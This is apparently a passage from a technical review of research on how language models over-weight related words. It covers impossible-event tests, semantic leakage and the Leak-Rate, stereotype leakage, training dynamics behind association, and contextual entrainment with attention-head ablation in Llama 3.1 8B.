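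| Relatedness | 176.2 | 197.6 |
| Typicality | 128.8 | 127.4 |
| Frequency | 394.3 | 302.5 |

All six effects went in the expected direction. Models were right more often when the possible word was more related, more typical or more common, and wrong more often when the impossible word had these qualities. Relatedness therefore had an effect that typicality and frequency do not explain. This fits the human ratings, which were slightly higher for words like "guest" than for words like "medication", so models that followed typicality alone should have slightly favoured "guest".

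Frequency had the highest χ² values, which don't translate directly into percentage points but do mean that leaving out how common the words were worsened the regression's fit the most. Kauf and colleagues also found that sentences with more common nouns had higher probabilities in their three next-word models, while noun frequency did not affect people's plausibility ratings. Across sentence pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and its impossible counterpart, the probabilities of the two versions were also correlated, at 0.57 or higher in every model. Much of a sentence's probability thus came from which words it contained, regardless of their order.

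Michaelov and colleagues call word frequency a possible confound that future work should study. It can't easily explain why the models scored lower on "guest" against "medication" than on "guest" against "stamp", because the related and unrelated impossible words are largely the same nouns, used in different sentences. Frequency could still have shifted all the scores up or down. If the nouns for things were on average more common than the nouns for people, every comparison between them would be harder, which would explain part of the shortfall below 50%. But the same shift would also have affected "guest" against "stamp", where the models scored well above chance.

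### How far the findings extend

Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only animacy violations. This probably doesn't make the models look worse than they are, since animacy seems to be one of the easier distinctions for them. Even the smallest models that Kauf and colleagues tested, including a reduced version of GPT-2, did consistently well on pairs like the one with the teacher and the laptop. But Michaelov and colleagues' results don't show whether relatedness misleads models as strongly when an event is impossible for another reason, such as an object being too heavy to lift.

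Another objection is that the impossible sentences could be read figuratively, or as the start of a longer sentence that makes sense. The full stop at the end partly rules out the second reading. Michaelov and colleagues add that the English sentences were written to avoid both readings, and that human raters found the impossible versions significantly less plausible than the possible ones. The Mandarin sentences had no such check but gave a similar result.

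This is a good reply for human readers but a less conclusive one for models. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu and colleagues note that researchers can tell people to read a sentence literally but have no obvious way to impose this on a model's probabilities, and that training text is full of non-literal language. If a sentence describes a wizard's fire-breathing pet, "dragon" is an excellent prediction even though dragons don't exist. Still, a brake giving a car a parking ticket is hard to read as a figure of speech, and such readings would have to be common to explain errors in two thirds of the pairs.

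The sets of sentences are also small. This matters little for the main English result, because a drop of 45 points is much too large to come from chance variation among 155 sentences. The Mandarin scores are less certain, because guessing on 58 pairs would give between 22 and 36 right answers about 95% of the time, and five of the 25 models fall in that range. Testing many models doesn't make up for having few sentences. The 40 models gave 6,200 answers for each English comparison, but all to the same 155 items, so an oddity in one sentence could affect many answers at once. The regression partly allows for this by treating each sentence separately.

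Lepori and colleagues later retested the pairs that contrast a related but impossible word with an unrelated but possible one. They also found that probabilities were "systematically misled", although measurements taken inside the models did better. Because they used the same English sentences and many of the same models, their result does more to confirm the earlier calculation than to show that the finding applies more widely.

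Michaelov and colleagues tested only base models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. In a fourth experiment, on model size and training, they did not find that either removed the problem. Chatbots go through further training and often reason before they answer, so these scores may not apply to them.

### Tests on which models do well

Other recent studies report much better results, which seem to conflict with these findings. In *Shades of Zero*, for example, Hu and colleagues gave their 70 phrases about everyday activities to five language models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Llama 3 with 70 billion. In every model, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings and rose for improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones, in that order. The differences remained after they controlled for how common the endings were. A program that predicted words only from counts of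 word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four groups.

This is good evidence that language models can distinguish unusual events from impossible ones. But Hu and colleagues did not design the phrases to set relatedness against possibility, and they did not measure relatedness. For "washing your hair with", the improbable ending is "detergent" and the impossible one is "a rainbow". Detergent is for washing, so a model could find the right answer from relatedness alone. Relatedness doesn't help with every phrase, since a freezer belongs in a kitchen as much as an airfryer does.

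Their improbable events were also not very improbable. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated them 45.6 on average, compared with 5.0 for the impossible ones, and called them probable in 36% of trials. A model could therefore tell the improbable events from the impossible ones by typicality alone. That would be much harder with words like "guest" and "medication", which were both rated near the bottom of their scale.

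Before their main experiments in *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) checked whether their models gave plausible sentences a higher probability than implausible ones. For example, they compared digging a hole with a shovel or a fork, and putting meat in the fridge or the closet. Without any context to suggest otherwise, every model, base or instruction-tuned, favored the plausible version every time.

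In these items, too, the cues favor the same word. Both events are possible, since a person can dig a hole with a fork. "Shovel" is both the typical tool and the word most closely associated with digging, so a program that only measured relatedness would probably also get a very high score. The models with perfect scores include the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Michaelov and colleagues also tested. On pairs like "guest" and "medication", these two models were right only 31% and 40% of the time, respectively.

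## Irrelevant concepts that shape generated text

The tests so far compared the probabilities a model assigns to two words, but the model might almost never write either one. Researchers can also let a model write freely and check whether its text is about something in the prompt that should not have influenced it.

GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, continued the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage and collected many examples. GPT-4o gave "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat, as the favorite food of a man who likes koalas. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave paella as the meal of a man who had watched a flamenco concert. Most of these continuations describe things that could happen, but they seem too closely tied to the earlier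 concept.

The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak into the generated text, even when the sentence uses the idiom figuratively. In one prompt, a woman gives a man "the green light" for a project, and he later sends out an invitation in a colored envelope. GPT-3.5 made the envelope bright green. In another, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and GPT-4o continued the story with an injured ankle.

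Gonen and colleagues call the influence in such cases "undue", meaning that the generated text is more closely related to the prompt than one would expect in natural text. However, they used a different standard to choose their prompts, requiring that the concept should have no bearing on what the model has to supply.

### How the Leak-Rate works

For every test prompt there is a control prompt without the concept. The control for the koala prompt is simply "His favorite food is". The model continues both prompts, and a program scores how similar each continuation is to the concept, here "koalas". The Leak-Rate is the share of cases in which the test continuation is closer to the concept, with ties counting as half:

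$$\text{Leak-Rate} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i^{\text{test}} > s_i^{\text{control}} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } s_i^{\text{test}} = s_i^{\text{control}} \\ 0 & \text{if } s_i^{\text{test}} < s_i^{\text{control}} \end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between the concept and the continuation, and *N* is the number of comparisons. The following four prompts, with their continuations and similarities, are invented:

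| Test prompt | Control continuation | Test continuation | Control similarity | Test similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes the sea. His favorite building is | the town hall | a lighthouse | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1 |
| She likes snow. Her favorite drink is | coffee | iced tea | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1 |
| She likes owls. She works as a | teacher | teacher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| He likes trains. His favorite fruit is | an apple | a mango | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 |

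The scores add up to 2.5 out of 4, a Leak-Rate of 62.5%. Gonen and colleagues take 50% to mean no leakage, because if the concept had no influence, the test continuation should be closer to it about as often as the control continuation.

### Results for models of 2023 and 2024

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts by hand, about colors, animals, food, music, jobs and other subjects. They tested three OpenAI models and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, five of them base models and five instruction-tuned. Each model continued each prompt ten times at each of four temperatures. (Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words. At zero, a model always takes the most probable one.)

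Three systems measured similarity. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, while SentenceBERT and a system from OpenAI turn each text into a single vector and take the cosine between the two vectors. The table gives the Leak-Rates in percent, averaged over the four temperatures.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
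| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, base / tuned | 66.8 / 72.6 | 64.9 / 71.7 | 72.8 / 77.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, base / tuned | 70.4 / 71.5 | 65.1 / 65.2 | 73.6 / 78.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, base / tuned | 71.9 / 75.4 | 63.2 / 66.8 | 75.9 / 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, base / tuned | 69.6 / 78.1 | 65.9 / 68.8 | 75.5 / 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, base / tuned | 71.6 / 76.3 | 68.1 / 71.2 | 75.2 / 77.3 |

Every score is well above 50%. Gonen and colleagues report a chance probability below 10^-100, which is too small to come from 109 prompts, so they presumably counted repeated answers to the same prompt as separate evidence. But the scores are above chance even if each prompt counts only once. Tossing a coin for each of the 109 prompts would give a score between about 41% and 59% in 95% of cases, and the lowest score in the table is 61.2%.

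The instruction-tuned Llamas scored higher than their base models in all 15 comparisons, although the difference for Llama 2 13B was tiny by SentenceBERT and not significant by BERTScore. Gonen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the extra training rewards answers with more content and that these are more likely than generic answers to pick up the concept.

Llama models leaked most at temperature zero, which suggests that the related continuations are often the most probable ones rather than products of random sampling. The OpenAI models showed no clear trend with temperature.

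As a check on the automatic scores, two native English speakers who did not know the study's purpose judged which continuation was more related to the concept, or chose neither. Their judgments gave the tuned Llama 3 70B a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the three automatic scoring systems. The judges agreed with each other fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.68) but less well with BERTScore (0.39). The automatic scores may therefore be somewhat too high, but the judges also noticed the shift toward the concept.

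The effect also occurs in other languages. Gonen and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese and Hebrew, and also made mixed prompts that start in one of these languages and end in English. By human judgment, GPT-4o's Leak-Rates in these four settings were between 70.6% and 78.4%. Measured with SentenceBERT, however, its rate for Chinese was only 48.9%, which would mean no leakage. Gonen and colleagues explain that SentenceBERT was trained mainly on English text, so the low score probably reflects poor measurement.

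Irrelevant concepts also leak into longer texts. When GPT-4o was asked to write a story about a child named Coral, it put her in a coastal town called Seaview, where she collects shells and meets playful dolphins. Stories for 23 such names had Leak-Rates of 61% to 79%, depending on the measure, after the researchers removed the name itself. The model also suggested blueberry pancakes to a user with a blue pan and chicken alfredo to one with a white pan. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that even a word a model is told to keep secret can leak into a story.

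Gonen and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2025, but it tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages do not describe current models.

### Is the influence really undue?

The Leak-Rate measures how often a continuation moves closer to the concept, but not how far. In the invented example, "iced tea" counts as much as "a lighthouse", although its similarity to the concept rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.42 for "a lighthouse". A model with many barely noticeable shifts can therefore score higher than a model with a few absurd ones.

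A low score isn't necessarily good, because a model that ignores its context completely would get exactly 50%. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found that the smallest ones often wrote the same continuation whatever color the prompt mentioned.

The measure also counts repetition as leakage. One of Smilga's models tended to repeat the concept, so a cake with tangerine orange icing also had tangerine orange candles. Another model, after reading that a house was painted green, wrote that a woman "saw a green house", which is a normal way to refer to the same house. These cases may be contextual entrainment and need not involve relatedness. One of the best-known examples by Gonen and colleagues has the same problem, since GPT-4o gave "ant-covered chocolate" as the favorite food of a man who likes ants. But repetition can't explain the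 examples that link koalas to eucalyptus and flamenco to paella.

A more serious problem is that 50% is the wrong baseline for coherent writing. A novelist who mentions that a man likes yellow probably has a reason, and may well use that detail in the next sentence. The control continuation can't take koalas into account because its prompt doesn't mention them. Any writer who lets the first sentence influence the second should therefore score above 50%. Smilga makes the related point that leakage isn't bad in itself and can help keep a text coherent.

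In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I lost my keys on the way here" before openings such as "Her passion is", and tested 12 small Llama and Qwen models. They chose the added sentences for their emotional tone, not for any strong association with the answer. Even so, the Leak-Rates measured with SentenceBERT were between 65% and 91%, compared with 61% to 72% in the study by Gonen and colleagues. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that a score of 70% doesn't require a concept like "koalas" that points to one particular answer.

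Some of these continuations are sensible. For example, after a sentence about a woman finding a long-lost letter in her attic, one model wrote about a painting that revealed a message hidden for decades. Köprü and colleagues add that the usual Leak-Rate compares single words with whole sentences, a comparison they consider ill-defined.

Gonen and colleagues did not compare the models' continuations with natural text, for instance by having people complete the same 109 prompts. They would need such a comparison to show that the influence is undue by their own definition. Their human judges decided which continuation was more related to the concept, but not whether it was too related. The study therefore shows that the concepts influence what the models write, but the claim that this influence is excessive rests on the examples. Some of these are convincing. Hardly anyone would expect a man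 to live on eucalyptus leaves because he likes koalas, and no sensible reading of "cold feet" leads to an ankle injury.

Other studies compare models with people, but on different tasks. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that text by language models stayed closer in meaning to its starting point than human discussions on Reddit did. On a measure of variety, the human discussions averaged 0.507 and the models' text 0.367. The comparison covers only six questions. Also, a discussion's starting point is its topic, so staying close to it isn't a mistake in the way the school bus example is.

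Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, studied assistants that store a user's preferences. Such an assistant might suggest fast tracks to someone who wants help falling asleep, because that person likes music with a strong rhythm. People and models saw a request and one stored preference, and had to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole answer on it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people did so 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, even though they were instructed to judge whether the preference applied.

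This is good evidence that those models gave irrelevant information more weight than people did. However, the task was a multiple-choice decision, and what counts as irrelevant depends on what the user wants, not on how often words occur together in text. Feng and colleagues also studied generated text. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, words from unrelated preferences, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more probable and shifted the answer towards a party.

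*PersistBench*, by Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives a model several stored facts about a user together with an unrelated request, and another model judges whether the facts inappropriately influenced the answer. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%. The researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers failed, so this figure doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use.

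The researchers then shuffled the stored facts between the requests, and the failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The models were still given irrelevant facts, but these no longer had the connections to the request that the researchers had looked for. In one original case, a user who is afraid of deep water asks for deep-sea documentaries, and models bring up the phobia. The drop suggests that irrelevant facts cause failures mostly when they are superficially related to the request. Failure rates also varied widely by model, with GPT-5.2 failing in 4% of the cases and a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters failing in 91%.

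### Guessing what a person is like

A more charitable explanation for the school bus driver is that the model may be inferring what kind of person likes yellow. Somebody who does might enjoy driving a yellow bus. On this view, leakage is an exaggerated form of reasonably inferring a person's profile from little evidence.

Models do build such profiles of users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, three facts about a user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's apartment. Another model checked every claim about the user. For each model tested, 35% to 49% of the claims were stereotypes or had no basis in the three facts. The tasks explain part of this, since describing an unseen apartment requires making things up. The rate was 59% for the apartment and 27% for the present.

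But inference can justify only a small part of the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 1,000 workers drive a school bus and that workers who like yellow are 1.5 times as likely to do so. Then 3 in 1,000 workers who like yellow drive a school bus. A careful reasoner who learned that someone likes yellow would consider the job slightly more likely but would still guess a more common one. Inference about the person also can't explain the effect for idioms, because getting cold feet before a speech isn't evidence about a person's ankles.

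*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether leakage comes from the model building a profile of the person it is asked about. In one version of a prompt, Henry likes koalas and the model must name Henry's favorite food. In another, Henry still likes koalas but the model must name Michael's favorite food. A third version uses "he" throughout. If the profile explanation is right, leakage should disappear or at least shrink when the model is asked about Michael.

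The researchers wrote 246 prompts in each of the three versions and tested nine models. Eight were the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the two sentences were about different people, every model's Leak-Rate stayed well above 50%, and four of the nine models leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

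Chen and colleagues conclude that this rules out the profile explanation, and that a concept only has to be present in the text to have an effect. The result shows that leakage doesn't need a link between the concept and the person, but profiles could still contribute. The Leak-Rate doesn't measure the size of a shift, so a model could get the same score in both versions even if its output moved much further towards eucalyptus when Henry is choosing his own food.

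The models may also have mixed up the two men. Pandia and Ettinger found that older models confused which fact belonged to which person. A model that attributes Henry's love of koalas to Michael could still be building a profile, but assigning the trait to the wrong man.

The experiment also doesn't rule out the explanation from coherence. A reader who learns that Henry likes koalas, and is then asked about Michael's food, may still assume that the two sentences are related. It is unclear whether the control prompts correct for this. According to the main text, they consist of the second sentence alone, which wouldn't correct for it. According to an appendix, they replace "koalas" with a general word such as "animals", which would partly correct for it, but the appendix's examples contain only the second sentence.

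Pulipaka and colleagues found something similar in a more natural setting. In 19 of their cases, the user asks for a story or a character, and the stored facts are about the user. In one, a brand strategist who collects typewriters wants ideas for a punk musician in a comic book, and models gave the musician the user's career and typewriters. The average failure rate across the 19 cases was 45%. The musician is not the user, so the models weren't inferring the musician's traits from evidence about him.

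### From koalas to gender bias

Gonen and colleagues suspected from the beginning that social biases are partly a form of this leakage. If a model continues "She works at the hospital as a" with "nurse" and the same sentence about a man with "doctor", one can say that "she" has leaked into the choice of job. Terra Blevins, who co-wrote the study, told Beeker in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information* that the mechanism is probably the same, because in both cases the model learns correlations from its training data.

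If so, a stereotype should affect an answer even when it has no link to the person, just as the koalas did. Chen and colleagues tested this with 124 concepts stereotypically associated with a gender, such as a cosmetics store, rugby or nursing. The model reads a sentence about a person and has to say what gender the person is likely to be. In the direct condition, the person has something to do with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In the indirect condition, the person only comes across it, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The control sentences are neutral, such as "Someone was walking down the street".

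After the neutral sentences, the nine models answered "female" 14.2% of the time. When the person merely came across a stereotypically female concept, that share rose to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, male and female, the shift towards the stereotype in the indirect condition was 73% as large as in the direct one.

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect without asking about gender at all. They gave the four base models only the first sentence and looked at the probabilities of the next word. For each sentence they added up the probabilities of words like "she" and "female", did the same for "he" and "male", and compared the odds with those after the control sentence:

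$$\Delta = \log \frac{P_{\text{concept}}(\text{female})}{P_{\text{concept}}(\text{male})} - \log \frac{P_{\text{control}}(\text{female})}{P_{\text{control}}(\text{male})}$$

Positive values are shifts towards female words, and negative values are shifts towards male ones. With the signs reversed for male concepts, the average shift towards the stereotype was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66, or 81% as large, in the indirect one. These shifts multiply the odds of the stereotypical gender by about 2.2 when the person shops at the store and by about 1.9 when the person walks past it.

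| Model | Female concepts, direct | Female concepts, indirect | Male concepts, direct | Male concepts, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 0.94 | −0.57 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.27 | 0.88 | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.23 | 1.02 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.19 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.08 |

The 81% average combines different results for female and male concepts. For female concepts, the direct shift was larger in every model. For male concepts, two of the four models shifted more when the person only came across the concept, and Qwen hardly shifted at all. The controls may partly explain this difference, because even gender-neutral concepts such as a coffee shop mostly moved the models slightly towards female words. This would make the shifts for female concepts look larger and those for male concepts look smaller.

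Coming across something is sometimes real evidence about a person. Some of the indirect sentences describe a person seeing an online ad for a store, and companies aim their ads at likely customers. But this evidence can't easily explain why the shifts are only about a quarter smaller for indirect sentences. Working as a nurse is much stronger evidence of someone's gender than mentioning a friend who is a nurse, so a model that weighed the evidence properly should shift much less in the second case. This experiment also avoids the main weakness of the Leak-Rate because it measures how large the shifts are.

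The link to semantic leakage is less certain. Both experiments show that a concept can affect an answer about a person it has little or nothing to do with, but this doesn't prove that both effects have the same mechanism. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the models that leak most also have the strongest gender bias, which would be one way to test this. Either way, tests of gender bias usually attach the stereotype to the person in question, so they would miss a bias that comes from something else in the scene.

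## How training to predict text can produce the bias

Language models can develop a preference for related words without developers programming it in, because relatedness helps to predict ordinary text and training seldom penalises the cases in which it leads to a wrong prediction.

### Why a text predictor learns the cue

Because coherent text stays on its topic, "doctor", "patient" and "medication" all occur more often in a text about a disease than in other texts. A model that raises the probability of all medical words together will predict such a text better, even if it has not yet learned what doctors and medications can do.

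A model turns a raw score for each word, called a logit, into a probability:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here *z* is the logit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Training only rewards the probability given to the word that comes next, so it penalizes some mistakes very little. Suppose a model gives "medication" a probability of 0.01 after "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", when 0.001 would be right (both numbers are invented). If the excess comes from the other words in proportion to their probabilities, the surprisal of any other next word rises by only about 0.013 bits. When "medication" is the next word, the same tenfold increase lowers surprisal by 3.3 bits, enough to offset about 250 of the mistakes.

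Each time a text names a person as the discoverer of something, training slightly lowers the logits of the words that did not appear, in proportion to their probabilities. With enough text and parameters, a model could in principle learn that medications don't discover cures. But the tests with impossible endings compare words like "guest" and "medication", which are both unlikely to appear in this sentence, so training provides very little information about which should rank higher.

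### When relatedness outweighs fit

An invented model with two weights makes it easier to see when the cue causes an error. Each word's logit depends on how well the word fits the event and how related it is to the context:

$$\text{score} = f \times \text{fit} + r \times \text{relatedness}$$

Suppose that in the parking-ticket sentence, "explorer" has a fit of 1.0 and a relatedness of 0.1, and "brake" has a fit of −0.5 and a relatedness of 0.6.

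| Weight of fit (f) | Weight of relatedness (r) | Score of "explorer" | Score of "brake" | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | explorer |
| 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | tie |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | brake |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | explorer |

"Brake" scores higher than "explorer" whenever *r*, the weight of relatedness, is more than three times *f*, the weight of fit. Doubling *f* while keeping *r* at 4 makes "explorer" score higher again, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the two weights. A model could therefore rely heavily on relatedness and still get every pair right.

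A model can also give a wrong answer while taking fit into account. With *f* = 1 and *r* = 4, "brake" leads by 0.5, which makes it about 1.6 times as probable as "explorer". If *f* were zero, "brake" would lead by 2.0 and be about 7.4 times as probable. Similarly, Gemma 2 9B usually ranked words like "guest" above words like "stamp" but below words like "medication".

Ordinary text does little to correct an excessive *r*. If the next word is "officer", with a fit of 1.0 and a relatedness of 0.6, it scores higher than "sandwich", with a fit of −0.5 and a relatedness of 0.1, for any positive weights. Such sentences still limit the weights to some extent, because training adjusts probabilities and not just rankings. But sentences in which the two cues disagree would best reveal the excess, and these are rare.

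Real models have millions or billions of weights, and no single weight represents fit or relatedness. The example only shows that a model can have useful information about both and still make the error.

### How training stores associations

Most current language models are Transformers. At each position in the text, components called attention heads determine which earlier words to take information from. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives how the earliest steps of training change the weights of a simplified Transformer that has attention but no feed-forward layers, the other main component.

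They found that three kinds of statistics about the training text closely approximate these early weights. One is how often a word directly follows another, as "truck" follows "red". Another is how interchangeable two words are, judged by the words that come before them. In a collection of simple children's stories, this links "they" with "she", but also "happy" with "sad". The remaining statistic, the context mapping, records which words appear anywhere earlier in the text:

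$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} P(\text{word } k{+}1 \text{ is } i,\ \text{word } m \text{ is } j) - \mu_j$$

*T* is the length of the text, and the last term centres the values around zero. In the children's stories, this mapping links "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat". It doesn't use grammar, so it captures that two words are related but not how. For example, an earlier "pond" counts towards "fish" whether the fish lives in the pond or has just left it.

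Training adds the statistics to the weights at different speeds. After *s* training steps of size *η*, the weights for direct succession have grown roughly in proportion to *sη*, and the weights that use the context mapping roughly in proportion to (*sη*)²/2. If *sη* is 0.02, these factors are 0.02 and 0.0002. The weights that select which earlier words to attend to grow more slowly still. Until they grow, the model roughly averages all the earlier words, much as researchers average vectors to measure relatedness.

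For the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained on sequences of 200 words, the mathematical guarantee covers only about five training steps at the smaller of the two step sizes they used. But in practice, the cosine between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data at that step size. With steps ten times as large, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then, the model was on average as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among about 210 words, down from all 3,000 in its vocabulary.

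Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, a full Transformer with 1.4 billion parameters. Early in training, its internal associations strongly resembled the predicted ones. The associations later drifted from those predictions, starting in the earlier layers, as the model learned more than association. The study explains how training can produce associations before it produces knowledge of who does what. It doesn't show that these early associations cause errors in a finished model, and Im and colleagues say the associations change the text a model produces only slightly.

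### Relatedness over the course of training

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, the fastText study mentioned earlier, looks at predictions instead of weights. Michaelov and colleagues analysed 1,418 versions of language models saved at different points in training. Most were Transformers, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The others were small Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier words.

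They calculated the probability each version gave to about 78,000 words in sentences from the web, none of which were in the models' training text. A regression then related these probabilities to three simple properties of each word:

$$\log P_{\text{model}}(w) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P_1(w) + \beta_2 \log P_5(w) + \beta_3\, \text{sim}(w, c) + \varepsilon$$

*P*₁ is the word's frequency, *P*₅ is its 5-gram probability and sim is its similarity to the context *c*, measured by the cosine between fastText vectors. The last term is the part that these three properties do not explain. If a five-word sequence did not occur in the corpus, the researchers used the last four words and multiplied the result by 0.4, and so on down to single words. In the main analysis, later context words counted more towards the similarity. In a four-word context, the weights would be 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

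The researchers put all the variables on a common scale to compare the coefficients, and found the same three phases in every kind of model.

| Phase | Frequency coefficient | 5-gram coefficient | Similarity coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply to its peak | dips slightly below zero | rises |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | dips briefly with Wikipedia vectors, less or not at all with web vectors |
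| 3 | levels off | levels off | levels off and stays positive |

The link with similarity appears after the first 10 to 100 steps, less than a thousandth of the way through the 143,000 steps of a full Pythia run. It lasts until the end of training, even when the regression accounts for frequency and 5-gram probability.

At the peak, the three properties together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in log probabilities, depending on the model. The fit is best when the influence of frequency is strongest, and frequency largely determines how good it is, so these figures don't show how much relatedness alone explains. The fit declines after the peak, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but it never falls below 50% after the earliest training steps.

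The similar results across designs suggest that the prediction task itself, and not just attention, produces the pattern. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of the models, six of each of three designs, on the same texts in the same order. From step 80 on, the predictions of any two of these models at the same step correlated at 0.93 or higher. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so larger models could develop differently.

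All this evidence is correlational, and Michaelov and colleagues say there is no direct evidence yet that similarity to the context plays a causal role in the predictions. Even a perfect predictor of text would probably have a positive similarity coefficient, because a 5-gram doesn't capture the topic of the wider text.

The regression also doesn't measure whether a word fits the event, so it can't be used to estimate the balance between *f* and *r* in the invented example. It shows that predictions follow relatedness from early on. The evidence that they follow it too much comes instead from the sentences with impossible endings. Replacing "stamp" with "medication" is an experimental change and not just a correlation, but it doesn't identify which part of the model is responsible.

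### Repetition as a separate cause

Repetition also makes words more probable, an effect that Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named contextual entrainment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, write their measure of it as the change in a word's logit when a context comes before the question:

$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \varnothing)$$

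The symbol ∅ means that there is no context, and *t* is the word, or more precisely the token, of interest. If a word's logit rose from 2 to 5 (invented numbers), Δ would be 3. The word would become about 20 times as probable relative to any word whose logit stayed the same. Kukreja and colleagues illustrate four kinds of context with the question "The capital of Germany is":

| Kind of context | Text before the question | Word measured |
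|---|---|---|
| Related | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris |
| Irrelevant | The water is warm. | warm |
| Random | Calculator. | Calculator |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich |

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. In every model, words that appeared in the context became more probable, even random ones. They typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and could become 10 to 100 times as probable. Relatedness can't explain the increase for "Calculator", which has nothing to do with German cities.

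Meaning still affects how strong the effect is. False statements raised the repeated word more than true ones did, and Kukreja and colleagues report that random and irrelevant contexts have weaker effects than related ones. They also found that entrainment changes with model size in opposite directions for related and random contexts. "Paris" may therefore gain both from having appeared and from being another capital. Because "Paris" is always in the context, these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

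Entrainment also differs from the better-known copying done by induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they raise the probability of "B". Entrainment doesn't require this repetition, since "Calculator" becomes more likely without any repeated word before it.

### Switching off attention heads

To find the attention heads behind entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B a switch that could set its output to zero. They left the model's weights unchanged and searched for the best switch settings using gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train models. They adjusted the settings to raise the logit of the correct answer above that of the distracting word, with a penalty that kept the number of heads switched off small. Because each switch is either on or off, they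 used a smooth approximation to work out which way to adjust it.

The researchers ran a separate search for each of 15 kinds of fact, such as the currencies of countries or the colours of fruit. Each search selected between 30 and 110 attention heads. The one for capital cities selected 36, or 3.5% of the model's heads. The table gives average results for capital-city questions that the search had not used.

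| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Difference | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The context raised the distracting word's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. The context still helped the correct answer, presumably because it made clear that the question was about capitals. The correct answer ranked first on average in all four conditions, so the distracting word usually did not become the top prediction.

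The model kept most of its other abilities. For instance, its accuracy at translation after seeing five examples fell only from 98.6% to 97.2%, counting an answer as correct if it was among the three most probable. Turning off the heads is therefore unlikely to have reduced entrainment only by damaging the model in general.

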